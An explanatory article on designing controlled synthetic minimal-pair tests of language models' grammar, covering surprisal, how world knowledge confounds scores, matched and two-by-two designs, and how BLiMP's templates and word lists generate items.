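# Controlled synthetic test sets for language models: separating knowledge of language from knowledge of the world

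## What these tests measure and why world knowledge interferes

A controlled synthetic test set is a large collection of program-generated sentences that researchers use to test whether a language model has learned the rules of a language. The sentences come in matched groups. Within each group, researchers change one linguistic feature and keep the words and real-world plausibility as constant as they can, so that only this feature can explain a difference in the model's responses. Psychologists and linguists had long written such sentences for experiments on people. Researchers began to use them widely on language models in the second half of the 2010s, once neural networks predicted text well enough to make testing their grammar worthwhile.

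### What a language model computes

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", an example from the textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), *N-gram Language Models*, "blue" and "clear" should get fairly high probabilities and "refrigerator" a tiny one. The model gets these numbers from practice on text. Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, describes one step of the training on the sentence "the cat is on the mat". After "cat", the network computes how likely each word of its vocabulary is. The training program compares this with the word that actually follows, "is", and adjusts the network's internal weights so that "is" will get a higher probability in similar contexts. (Large models work on tokens, which are words or pieces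 of words. The arithmetic is the same.)

Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words gives the probability of a whole sentence:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Jurafsky and Martin work through a small case with counts from 9,332 questions that people put to a restaurant guide for Berkeley, California. Their model is of the simplest kind and looks back only one word, where a modern model takes in the whole preceding text. For "I want English food" it gives these values, with natural logarithms added:

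| Step | Probability | Log-probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" at the start | 0.25 | −1.39 | 1.39 |
| "want" after "I" | 0.33 | −1.11 | 1.11 |
| "English" after "want" | 0.0011 | −6.81 | 6.81 |
| "food" after "English" | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| end of sentence after "food" | 0.68 | −0.39 | 0.39 |
| whole sentence | 0.000031 | −10.39 | 10.39 |

The log-probability is the logarithm of the probability. Programs add log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities because the product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store. Surprisal is the log-probability with the sign reversed, so an unexpected word has a high surprisal. Here "English" accounts for about two thirds of the total.

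The same counts give "I want Chinese food" a probability of about 0.00019 and a surprisal of 8.57, which makes it six times as probable as the sentence about English food. Both sentences are good English, and the gap comes from what people in Berkeley like to eat. Jurafsky and Martin point out that some of the probabilities in such a model reflect syntax, for example that a noun or an adjective usually follows "eat". Others reflect the habits of the people who produced the text. A sentence's probability combines the two, so one cannot tell from it alone how much comes from grammar.

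### Knowledge of a language and knowledge of the world

These tests are meant to measure what linguists call competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language. Noam Chomsky distinguished it from performance, the actual use of the language in concrete situations. Speakers make false starts, change plans and lose track of long sentences, so their speech is indirect evidence of what they know. *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Chomsky, 1965) gives the example "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up". The rules of English allow it, but most speakers would avoid it. Chomsky calls such a sentence grammatical, which is a matter of competence, but low in acceptability, which is a matter of performance.

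Linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules of a language, as distinct from the use of the language on a given occasion and from knowledge of the world. World knowledge is knowledge of what is true or usual in reality, for example, that cats eat fish. Plausibility is how well the content of a sentence fits world knowledge. Grammaticality and plausibility vary independently. "The cats eat fish" is grammatical and plausible, "The carrots eat cats" is grammatical but implausible, and "*The cats eats fish" is plausible but ungrammatical (linguists put an asterisk before a sentence that breaks a rule).

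"The cats eat fish" and "*The cats eats fish" form a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ in one respect, usually with one acceptable and the other not. An item is a set of matched sentences, and its conditions are the versions that differ in the feature under study. This pair is an item with two conditions. Adding "The cat eats fish" and "*The cat eat fish" makes it an item with four, in which each verb form is right once and wrong once. A test repeats the same conditions over many items so that the effects of particular words average out. The researcher usually computes the probability the model gives each version and checks whether the grammatical one scores higher, without asking the model any questions.

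This procedure infers competence from a record of performance, which is harder than it looks. Bailly and Gábor (2020) observe in *Emergence of Syntax Needs Minimal Supervision* that a collection of texts is a product of language use, which is shaped as much by communicative needs as by syntax. Models are trained to predict that use, not to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

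### Chomsky's argument from senseless sentences

The idea that grammar can be studied apart from sense and likelihood goes back to a few pages of Chomsky (1957), *Syntactic Structures*, and to two strings of words:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" are both nonsense, yet any speaker of English recognises that only the first is grammatical, so being grammatical cannot be the same as making sense. Chomsky also notes that "the book seems interesting" is grammatical and "the child seems sleeping" is not, although nothing in their meanings favours the first.

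He then makes a similar argument about probability. Presumably neither string, nor any part of either, had occurred in English before he wrote them, so a statistical model would have to rule out both on the same grounds. But speakers read the grammatical one with normal sentence intonation and the reversed one as a list of unrelated words, and they remember the grammatical one more easily. Similarly, a speaker who has never encountered "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile" still knows at once which one makes a sentence. Chomsky concludes that grammar is independent of meaning, and that probabilistic models do little to answer some of the central questions about syntax.

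The step about unseen strings has not held up, because it assumes that a statistical model can only count what has occurred. A model can also generalise from words that behave alike. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira fitted a simple model of this kind to newspaper text and found the reversed string about 200,000 times less probable than the grammatical one. Chomsky's claim that grammatical and ungrammatical word sequences would be scattered throughout a list ranked by probability has more support. When Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, pooled sentences from several test sets, the probabilities of the good and bad sentences overlapped heavily, even with a model of 70 billion parameters. This is why the tests compare sentences within a pair instead of setting a general cut-off.

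### How world knowledge gets into the score

Comparison within a pair removes much of the difficulty, but world knowledge can still decide the outcome. Consider an example from Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*:

The dogs in the neighbourhood often bark / *barks.

An English verb agrees in number with its subject. To get this sentence right by rule, a model has to identify "dogs" as the subject, keep track of its being plural, and ignore the singular noun "neighbourhood", which is closer to the verb. But a model that has stored what typically barks can also match the verb to "dogs" without analysing the sentence. "Dogs" then works as a lexical cue, a word in the context that makes another word likelier by association alone. Both methods produce "bark", so correct answers are not evidence for one over the other, no matter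 how many sentences of this sort are tested.

There was some reason to think this happens. Gulordava and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Jean-Philippe Bernardy and Shalom Lappin found that networks did better at long-distance agreement when they built rich representations of individual words, as one would expect if the networks relied partly on word meaning.

World knowledge can also make a model fail an item whose rule it may well have learned. Hu and colleagues used GPT-2 to compute the surprisals of the eight strings formed by combining "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". The ungrammatical "*The moon emerge" had a lower surprisal, meaning a higher probability, than the grammatical "The moons emerge". The Earth has one moon, and people seldom write about several. A string's probability depends both on how likely anyone is to express its message and on whether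 it is grammatical, and in this comparison the message had the larger effect. Scoring the result as a grammatical error would penalize the model for its knowledge of the world.

A test of grammar has to rule out frequent word sequences as well as world knowledge, because either can lead a model to the right answer without grammar. One early network correctly favoured "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" over "*Is the little boy who crying is hurt?", which seemed to show that it had learned how English forms questions. But Linzen recounts the later finding that a model that looks back only one word, and so cannot represent sentence structure, shows the same preference, because "who is" is much more common than "who crying".

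Ordinary measures of a model's quality can also miss grammatical errors, because hard sentences are rare. Linzen reports that in English Wikipedia, 95% of subject-verb pairs have no attractor, a noun of the opposite number between the subject and verb that could mislead a model. Only 0.25% have three or more. A model can therefore get nearly all of the difficult cases wrong and still predict the average word very well. In one 2018 comparison of two networks, the one that was better at predicting the average word made three times as many agreement errors as the other when there were four attractors.

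Those results concern small networks of the time. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that large models now nearly match humans at rating the acceptability of sentences and exceed them on agreement, though they represent linguistic information in strikingly different ways from humans. High accuracy is therefore no longer surprising, but test builders still have to find out how a model achieves it.

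### Formal and functional competence

Writers on language models often distinguish grammar from world knowledge using terms from *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024). Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules and statistical regularities of a language. It includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are", and that "a days" is wrong while "a beautiful five days" is fine. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world, and it draws on formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social reasoning. These tests are meant to measure formal competence, and world knowledge is the part of functional competence that most often interferes.

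Brain research motivates the distinction. Certain areas in the frontal and temporal lobes respond when people read, hear or produce sentences, but respond little during arithmetic, logic or music. People who have lost nearly all language after a stroke can sometimes still play chess and do arithmetic. Mahowald and colleagues use this evidence to warn against taking fluent text as proof of good thinking, or bad thinking as proof of poor language. In 2024 they judged that models were close to human level in formal competence in English but inconsistent in functional competence. The gap has since narrowed. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, which averaged 85% on language tasks and 81% on reasoning about the physical world.

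Researchers dispute whether the two competences can be separated. Some neuroscientists reject the division even for the brain. For models, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found mixed evidence. Han and colleagues found largely separate mechanisms, as did Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) for arithmetic, in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* Test builders can proceed before the dispute is settled, because a behavioural test needs sentences on which grammar and world knowledge would lead to different answers, and such sentences exist whether or not a model handles the two in different places.

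### Two traditions of test material

Some such sentences come from the psychology of reading. Researchers who study how people process sentences write small sets by hand, match the conditions closely, and then time readers or ask them questions. Several tests for models began as adaptations of this material. For example, a 2018 set by Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen includes "The farmer that the parents love swims/*swim", one of several constructions based on earlier experiments with people. The accuracy of networks at the time dropped sharply on sentences of this kind, which hardly ever appear in ordinary text.

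The other tradition comes from computer science, where a program fills sentence frames from word lists to generate tens of thousands of sentence pairs. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, SyntaxGym supplied 1,018 English pairs, written by hand to avoid implausible sentences. BLiMP supplied 66,993, generated from templates, some sensible and some absurd. A researcher can read every sentence in a small set and test it on people, but a few odd words can skew the result. Odd words have less effect in a large set, but it contains sentences that nobody has read.

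Collecting real sentences from existing text doesn't avoid the choice. Gulordava and colleagues searched collections of grammatically annotated text for agreement across at least three intervening words and found only 41 usable sentences in English. Real sentences also tend to be plausible, like the one about the barking dogs.

### The steps of building a test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has learned that a verb agrees with its subject when another noun comes between them. The researcher would follow roughly these steps, in order.

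1. State the rule, and write down which version of each sentence should be more probable if the model has learned it. Write down too what a model would do that relied on world knowledge, or on the nearest noun.
2. Design the conditions so that these explanations predict different results, with wording and plausibility the same throughout.
3. Write the templates, which are sentence frames with slots, and the word lists that fill them. Decide how many items the program should produce.
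4. Remove the world knowledge that is left. The researcher can swap the content words for random real ones of the same form, which gives grammatical nonsense in Chomsky's manner, or put in invented words such as "wug". Or she can keep real words and supply a premise, so that world knowledge favours no answer or favours the wrong one.
5. Score the model, usually by comparing log-probabilities, and run a crude model on the same items. If one that sees only the last few words does just as well, the items do not test the rule.
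6. Try the sentences on people. Generated items can be ambiguous or simply bad, and a model should not lose marks where speakers of the language disagree.
7. Work out which of the explanations from step 1 the results exclude.

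## Designing the comparison so that wording and plausibility are constant

The conditions of an item follow from the claim that the researcher wants to test. If the claim is about agreement across another noun, as in "The key to the cabinets is rusty", two cruder habits would also produce many correct verbs. A model might match the verb to the nearest noun, or it might simply favour "is", the commoner form. The researcher can tell the three apart by varying the number of both nouns:

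| Beginning of the sentence | Verb by the rule | Verb by nearest noun | Verb by habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | is | is |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are | is |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | is |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are | is |

A model that has learned the rule gets all four right, while a model that follows any one of the cruder habits gets two. If the set had only the first and last rows, a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would score 100%. The adjective also has to suit both nouns, as "rusty" does, so that it does not favour either keys or cabinets as the subject. With "the dogs in the neighbourhood", by contrast, only the dogs can bark, so a model could identify the subject from the meaning of "bark".

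### What has to match

Apart from the feature under study, the conditions should have the following in common:

- the content words, meaning the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs;
- the length, because each additional word multiplies the probability of the string by a number below one;
- the frequency of any word that has to change;
- any lexical cues to the target;
- the distance between the word that sets the requirement, such as the subject, and the target that has to meet it, such as the verb;
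- the plausibility of what the sentence describes.

A pair that ignores this list can give a badly misleading result. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, compare "*The key to the cabinets are on the table" with a grammatical sentence, twice as long, about a key too rusted to fit into its keyhole. GPT-2's probabilities for the two differ by a factor of 146 trillion. They write that the grammatical sentence is the more probable one, but this must be a slip, since they offer the figure as an example of a model ranking an ungrammatical sentence above a grammatical one. The gap comes from length and subject matter, whereas grammar would have favored the longer sentence.

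Smaller mismatches matter too. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether models give improbable events a higher probability than impossible ones. Accuracy fell when the word that made an event impossible was more frequent, more typical or closer in meaning to its context, and frequency had the clearest effect. Those pairs test world knowledge, but the same factors affect the probability a model gives any sentence.

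The distance between related parts of a sentence is easy to overlook. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained models on altered versions of English to see whether "impossible" languages are harder to learn. In one version the verb's ending comes straight after the verb, as in "He clean s his very messy bookshelf". In another, a counting rule puts the "s" several words later. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), Leivada, Montero and colleagues recount an objection by the linguist Tim Hunter. The second version uses a counting rule and also separates the ending from its verb, so the comparison cannot show which of these changes makes it harder to learn.

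*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), the large generated set, pairs sentences that are equal in length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. Where equal length is impossible, the researcher can score only the words that both sentences share. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, compare the probability of the common ending in "The book on the chair is blue" and "*The book was on the chair is blue". They also lengthen both versions with phrases such as "in the room", so that the distance grows equally in the two.

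### Why the two sentences should share a message

Hu and colleagues give a mathematical justification for matched pairs. They treat every string in a body of text as the outcome of two steps. Someone has a message to express, and then puts it into words, either according to the rules or with an error. The same string can come about in several ways, so its probability is a sum over all possible messages *m* and over both outcomes *g* (1 for grammatical, 0 for faulty):

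P(s) = Σₘ Σ_g P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The three factors, from right to left, are how likely anyone is to express the message, how likely the speaker is to get it right or wrong, and how likely this string is to result.

A few assumptions make the sum manageable. Each message has exactly one grammatical string. The error rate, ε (epsilon), is small and about the same for every message. An error takes one of K forms, all equally likely. Nearly all the probability of a grammatical string then comes from people who meant its message and expressed it correctly:

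P(good) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

An ungrammatical string can come about only through an error. Strings that need two or more errors are so rare that one can ignore them, which leaves

P(bad) ≈ (ε / K) × P(m′)

where m′ is the message the speaker most likely intended. Dividing the first by the second, and treating 1 − ε as 1, gives

P(good) / P(bad) ≈ (K / ε) × P(m) / P(m′)

If the two strings share a message, the last fraction equals 1 and only K/ε remains, whether the message is ordinary or strange.

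With an error rate of 0.01 and ten possible errors, K/ε is 10 / 0.01 = 1,000, so the grammatical sentence is 1,000 times as probable as its partner. Now suppose the pair is badly matched, and the message behind the ungrammatical sentence is 10,000 times as likely as the other message. The ratio becomes 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1, so the ungrammatical sentence is ten times as probable as the grammatical one, even though the error rate and the number of possible errors are the same as before.

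Hu and colleagues illustrate this with "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "*He went to the store herself". Only the first word differs, but people write about men far more often than about anyone called Cordelia. So a model that gives the second sentence a higher probability may still have learned how "herself" works.

Their eight strings about the moon are a small example of the same thing. Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". The other five are not, and seven pairs of a grammatical and an ungrammatical string differ in a single word. "*The moon emerge" belongs to two of those pairs, because changing one word turns it into either "The moon emerges" or "The moons emerge". Its most likely message is about a single moon, so of the two, only "The moon emerges" shares its message. GPT-2 gave it a lower surprisal than "The moons emerge", which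 looks like a mistake, but those two strings have different messages. On average, GPT-2 gave the three grammatical strings lower surprisals than the five ungrammatical ones.

The agreement test has the same problem. In lecture slides, Futrell (2026) compares "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" with "*The key to the cabinets are rusty". GPT-2 makes the grammatical sentence only about 3.25 times as probable, far short of 1,000. One likely reason is that people often make this error, since the plural "cabinets" stands right before the verb. Another is that the ungrammatical sentence is probably about one key, so the two sentences express different messages. Comparing "is" with "are" after "The key to the cabinets" keeps the message constant but brings in the different frequencies of the two verbs. An item with all four combinations of noun and verb allows both comparisons.

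### Three predictions and their results

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this account and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using two models for each language.

They expected, first, that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would be correlated, because both depend on the same message. They also expected the correlation to be weaker in pairs whose meanings are further apart. They measured this distance with a separate model that represents sentence meanings as lists of numbers. The results in both languages mostly matched these expectations. This is the least informative of the three results, because two sentences that share nearly all their words would have similar probabilities under almost any theory.

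The second prediction is that pairs with a larger gap in log-probability should also have a larger gap in human acceptability ratings. The English sentences came from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and the Chinese ones from a syntax textbook. Raters had judged each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. Hu and colleagues removed badly mismatched pairs, such as one that paired a sentence about bruised apples with "*The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". The gaps were correlated in both languages. In English the correlation weakened as the meanings diverged, as predicted, but the Chinese data showed no clear sign of this. The Chinese set was smaller, with 213 pairs against 1,883, and its meanings varied less.

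The third prediction was that the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would overlap in a pooled set. Even after adjustments for length and word frequency, a randomly drawn grammatical sentence outscored a randomly drawn ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within pairs, the same models were right about 80% of the time. The difference is modest, but 75% was the result with the best adjustment.

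More generally, no cut-off on the probability of a string could separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, because grammatical sentences have no maximum length and their probability shrinks towards zero as they grow. Any ungrammatical string with a probability above zero is therefore more probable than infinitely many grammatical ones.

### The objection that odd sentences score just as badly

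Leivada and colleagues deny that probabilities reveal what a model knows about grammar. They argue that if every pair in a test consists of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, the test allows only one cause of a low probability. They compare this to judging the salt in food by people's faces. When every dish is either fine or too salty, people will look disgusted only when there is too much salt, but in an ordinary restaurant they could be reacting to something else, such as the oregano.

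The researchers therefore included other causes of high surprisal. They changed the endings of 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", in four ways, one of which made the sentence ungrammatical. They then measured surprisal in eight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. If surprisal reflected grammar in particular, it should have been highest for the ungrammatical version.

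| Version | Ending | Expected surprisal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less frequent | cold beer | lowest | no reliable difference from the original |
| Pragmatically odd | cold tears | second lowest | level with the ungrammatical version in seven models, higher in one |
| Semantically odd | cold laptops | second highest | higher than the ungrammatical version in all eight |
| Ungrammatical | water cold | highest | well above "cold beer" in all eight |

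The semantically odd version had higher surprisal than the ungrammatical one, by 2.3 to 4.7 units depending on the model. Leivada and colleagues conclude that ungrammaticality has no distinctive effect on probability, and that a difference in probability cannot by itself show that a model knows syntax.

These results fit the derivation. "Cold water" and "cold laptops" are both grammatical but express different messages, so the gap between them reflects how much rarer the second message is. "Water cold" has the same words, length and probable message as "cold water", so the gap there reflects the error. The derivation doesn't imply that an error lowers probability more than a strange idea does. With the numbers used above, an error divides the probability by 1,000, and a strange idea can easily be more than a thousand times rarer than an ordinary one. Of the four comparisons, only "cold water"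 against "water cold" is a matched test of grammar, and there the models' average response favored the grammatical phrase.

The experiment shows that nobody can infer an error from a low probability alone. The researcher can make that inference only because she built the pair to differ in nothing but grammar. Leivada and colleagues also acknowledge that their material includes only one form of each kind of violation, and that an adjective after its noun is normal in Spanish and other languages the models may have learned.

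In an earlier article, Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther raise a related objection to the pairing itself. People can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a second sentence for comparison already differs from them. A study that rates people on single sentences and models on pairs applies two standards.

Hu and colleagues reply that a fair test has to suit whoever takes it. The probability of a single sentence depends on its message, and comparing a pair of sentences is meant to remove that influence. This is a good defence of using pairs to find out what a model has learned, but it does not show that models judge sentences as people do, and a high score on pairs is no evidence of that either. A model might still represent grammaticality separately from probability, and Wang and colleagues found signs of this in models' internal states.

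### The two-by-two design

For some rules, no single pair of sentences can match in every respect. An example is the link between a question word and the place it leaves empty. In "I know what the guest devoured yesterday", linguists call "what" the filler and the missing object after "devoured" the gap. A filler needs a gap, and a gap needs a filler. Combining the presence or absence of each gives four sentences. The numbers below are invented surprisals, in bits, for the word "yesterday". (A bit is the unit of surprisal when the logarithm has base 2, so each additional bit halves the probability.)

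| | Without filler | With filler | Effect of the filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without gap | I know that the guest devoured the cake yesterday: 8 | *I know what the guest devoured the cake yesterday: 9 | +1 |
| With gap | *I know that the guest devoured yesterday: 14 | I know what the guest devoured yesterday: 11 | −3 |

Of the two sentences with "what", the grammatical one has the higher surprisal (11 against 9). "Yesterday" seldom comes straight after "devoured", which alone could raise the figure, so this comparison is not good evidence that the model has the rule backwards.

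Wilcox and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, dealt with this by using all four sentences. They subtracted the filler's effect with a gap from its effect without one, which here gives 1 − (−3) = 4 bits. This cancels whatever "what" adds in both rows and whatever a missing object adds in both columns. The remainder, called an interaction, measures how much filler and gap depend on each other. A result of zero means that the model has not connected them. They tested the interaction with a mixed-effects regression, a standard method in psycholinguistics that accounts for variation between items.

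*What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) measured surprisal at the same phrase in all four conditions and reported that typical networks of the time showed an interaction of about 4 bits in simple sentences. It also extended the design to islands, which are parts of a sentence where English does not allow a gap. If a model has learned about an island, the interaction should shrink towards zero when the gap is inside it.

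A single figure can hide where the effect comes from. In the invented example, three of the four bits come from the sentences with a gap, so the model has learned that a gap needs a filler but has hardly learned that a filler needs a gap. *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) therefore reports the two effects separately and measures each where it should appear, which in this example is at "the cake" when the object is present and at "yesterday" when it is missing. *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* (2019) keeps the single figure but adds up surprisal over the whole embedded clause. Anyone comparing published results has to check which method each paper used.

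A model can pass or fail depending on whether the test compares the two sentences of a pair directly or measures the effect of the filler. A parasitic gap is a gap inside an island that is acceptable in English only because a second gap follows it. "I know which guest the plan to flatter annoyed" is acceptable to many speakers, but "*I know which guest the plan to flatter annoyed Mary" is not. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) used direct comparisons to test eight models on pairs with two interacting gaps, including parasitic gaps. Every model except LLaMA gave the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability in the vast majority of cases.

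*Exploring Gaps in the APS* (2025) instead compared versions with and without a filler, using GPT-2 and 33 items, and reached a much more favourable conclusion. The filler lowered surprisal by 2.61 bits when both gaps were present and by 3.50 bits when only the second was, but raised it when only the first gap or neither was present. The study concludes that the model's knowledge extends to these complex sentences. But the direction of the effect depended only on whether the second gap was present. A model that always expects a gap after the main verb when the sentence has a question word earlier on would show the same pattern, even if it had learned nothing about the first gap. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that GPT-2 has learned the rule on parasitic gaps.

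### Whether implausibility really cancels

Automatic generation produces some strange sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that these do no harm because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in their probabilities still comes from grammar. In the derivation, both sentences express the same message, so its low probability cancels out.

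That holds only if implausibility lowers both log-probabilities by the same amount. The derivation assumes this by giving every message about the same error rate. But a model might track sentence structure less well when the words make no sense together, which would shrink the gap between the grammatical and ungrammatical versions. Or it might rely on meaning to find the subject, and make mistakes when the meaning doesn't help. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, note that matching plausibility within a pair leaves open whether plausibility and grammaticality interact.

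Crossing the two factors tests this, again with four sentences:

- The chefs eat the carrots. / *The chefs eats the carrots.
- The carrots eat the chefs. / *The carrots eats the chefs.

Both lines use the same words and differ only in who eats whom. The researcher computes the gap in log-probability between the good and bad versions in each line and compares the two gaps. If the gaps are equal over many items, implausibility affects the good and bad versions equally. If the second gap is smaller, a test made of strange sentences underestimates what the model can do with ordinary ones.

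McCoy and Griffiths built two large sets of sentence pairs, one set plausible and the other implausible, and used them to test small networks trained on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children. With repeated structures excluded, a standard network chose the right sentence in 73.2% of the plausible pairs and 71.2% of the implausible ones. A network with additional preparatory training scored 73.3% and 72.1%. Li and Kim used the same sets on 25 larger models, but read grammaticality from internal states instead of probabilities. Accuracy averaged 1.06 percentage points lower on the implausible sentences, and individual models ranged from a slight gain to a loss of 4.34 points.

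The interaction is therefore small on average, but it can matter for particular constructions. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) examined structural priming, the tendency of a sentence to make a following sentence of the same structure more probable. When the first sentence was nonsensical, the effect became uneven across the constructions being compared, so the model's handling of structure depended partly on plausibility.

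Accuracy also doesn't measure how much more probable the grammatical sentence is under the model. A pair counts as correct whether that sentence is twice as probable as the ungrammatical one or a thousand times as probable, so the gap can shrink a great deal before any answer changes. A test builder who includes implausible items should label them, report them separately from the plausible ones, and compare the sizes of the gaps as well as accuracy.

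## Building the generator: word lists, templates and number of items

Once a researcher has defined the conditions of an item, a program can fill them with different words to generate thousands of items. Their quality depends on the word list and the templates, which people still write mostly by hand. BLiMP is a large-scale example of this method.

### How BLiMP's program writes a pair

The program has a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries, whereas two earlier generated sets had fewer than 200. Warstadt and colleagues annotated each entry for form (such as singular or plural), syntax (such as whether a verb takes an object or a clause) and meaning (such as whether a noun denotes something alive). The program uses the meaning annotations to choose words that meet selectional restrictions, a verb's limits on what its subject and object can be. For instance, the subject of "visit" has to be able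 to go somewhere.

BLiMP also tests these restrictions directly, with pairs such as "Danielle visited Irene" and "*The eye visited Irene". It is debatable whether the second sentence breaks a rule of English or just describes something impossible, so a builder who wants to exclude world knowledge should leave such pairs out.

Linguists wrote the templates, which give the order of the phrases in both sentences of a pair and the features that each phrase must have. One template produced "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "*The truck has ever tipped over". "Ever" is a negative polarity item, a word that needs a negation, a question or a similar context. The template consists of a subject, "has", an adverb and any verb phrase. The program draws a verb from the whole vocabulary, looks up which arguments it takes and draws suitable nouns for them. The verb may therefore have no object in one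 pair and be followed by a clause in the next. Both sentences of a pair always get the same verb phrase, which keeps their content matched.

Warstadt and colleagues call each contrast a paradigm. BLiMP has 67 paradigms of 1,000 pairs each, covering 12 areas of grammar that syntax textbooks commonly discuss. Some rules have more than one paradigm. For agreement between determiner and noun, one paradigm changes the noun ("that grocery store/*stores") and another changes the determiner ("those/*that horses"). The choice of 1,000 pairs assumes that this is enough to keep random noise small. Human raters agreed with the labels for 96.4% of a sample of pairs.

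### BLiMP scores then and now

A model's score is the percentage of the 67,000 pairs that it gets right. GPT-2 scored highest in the original comparison. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) ran seven later open models on the same pairs, and the table includes three of them.

| Model or rater | Accuracy (%) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model, which sees four preceding words | 61.2 | Warstadt and colleagues |
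| LSTM, an older type of network | 69.8 | Warstadt and colleagues |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 81.5 | Warstadt and colleagues |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 81.9 | White and Arase |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 80.1 | White and Arase |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 78.4 | White and Arase |
| Individual people | 88.6 | Warstadt and colleagues |

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, found that BLiMP scores generally rise with model size and the amount of training text, although these figures show no improvement in grammar since GPT-2. The rise seems to level off among large models. In White and Arase's results, the larger Llama model scores half a point higher than the smaller one, while the larger Gemma and Qwen models score slightly lower than their smaller versions.

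Current models do much better when researchers ask them directly which sentence is more natural. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, had Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna judge 348 BLiMP pairs this way. The majority of the three models disagreed with the label on only 1.7% of the pairs, while at least half of the human raters rejected it on 5.5%. BLiMP has been public for years, so these models may have seen its items in training. Even so, a score of around 80% by sentence probability no longer shows that a model is missing a fifth of the grammar, because the score also depends on the words in the items and the scoring method.

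### A small template in full

To test agreement across another noun, a researcher could write this template:

The [N1] [P] the [N2] [is/are] [ADJ].

| Slot | Words | Features and constraints |
|---|---|---|
| N1, the subject | metal: kettle, bucket, key, knife; fruit: melon, peach, pear | singular or plural |
| P | near, behind | the same in all conditions of an item |
| N2, the intervening noun | the same list | singular or plural; a different noun from N1 |
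| Verb | is, are | one version of the sentence with each |
| ADJ | rusty (metal), ripe (fruit), dirty (both) | has to suit both nouns |

The constraint on the adjective lets the program generate "The keys near the knife are rusty" but not "The keys near the melon are rusty".

The number of items follows from the lists:

- Two metal nouns: 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs, each with two possible adjectives, make 24 combinations.
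- Two fruits: 3 × 2 = 6 ordered pairs, each with two possible adjectives, make 12.
- One of each, in either order: 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 pairs, with "dirty" as the only possible adjective, make 24.

These 60 combinations and two prepositions give 120 items. Each of the two nouns can be singular or plural and the verb can be "is" or "are", so each item has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sentences. The template yields 960 sentences, or 480 minimal pairs, from seven nouns, three adjectives and two prepositions. If the researcher doubles every list, including the number of adjectives of each kind, the total rises to 8,576 pairs, almost 18 times as many, but they all still have the same structure.

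### Typical faults

Ambiguous word forms can ruin a pair. If the noun list contained "sheep", both "is" and "are" would be correct, so the pair would test nothing. White and Arase give a less obvious example, "The man bags". The template needs "bags" as a verb, but "man bags" is also a noun phrase.

Verbs are hard to annotate because many take different arguments in different senses. BLiMP counts "Rose wasn't boasting Mark" as unacceptable because "boast" normally takes no object, but "The spa boasts 10 pools" is fine. White and Arase, who rebuilt all 67 paradigms with words of controlled frequency, checked their verbs against two electronic dictionaries and examples from text. They still had to write lists by hand for constructions such as the passive. Some constructions had so few suitable rare words that the program had to use more common ones.

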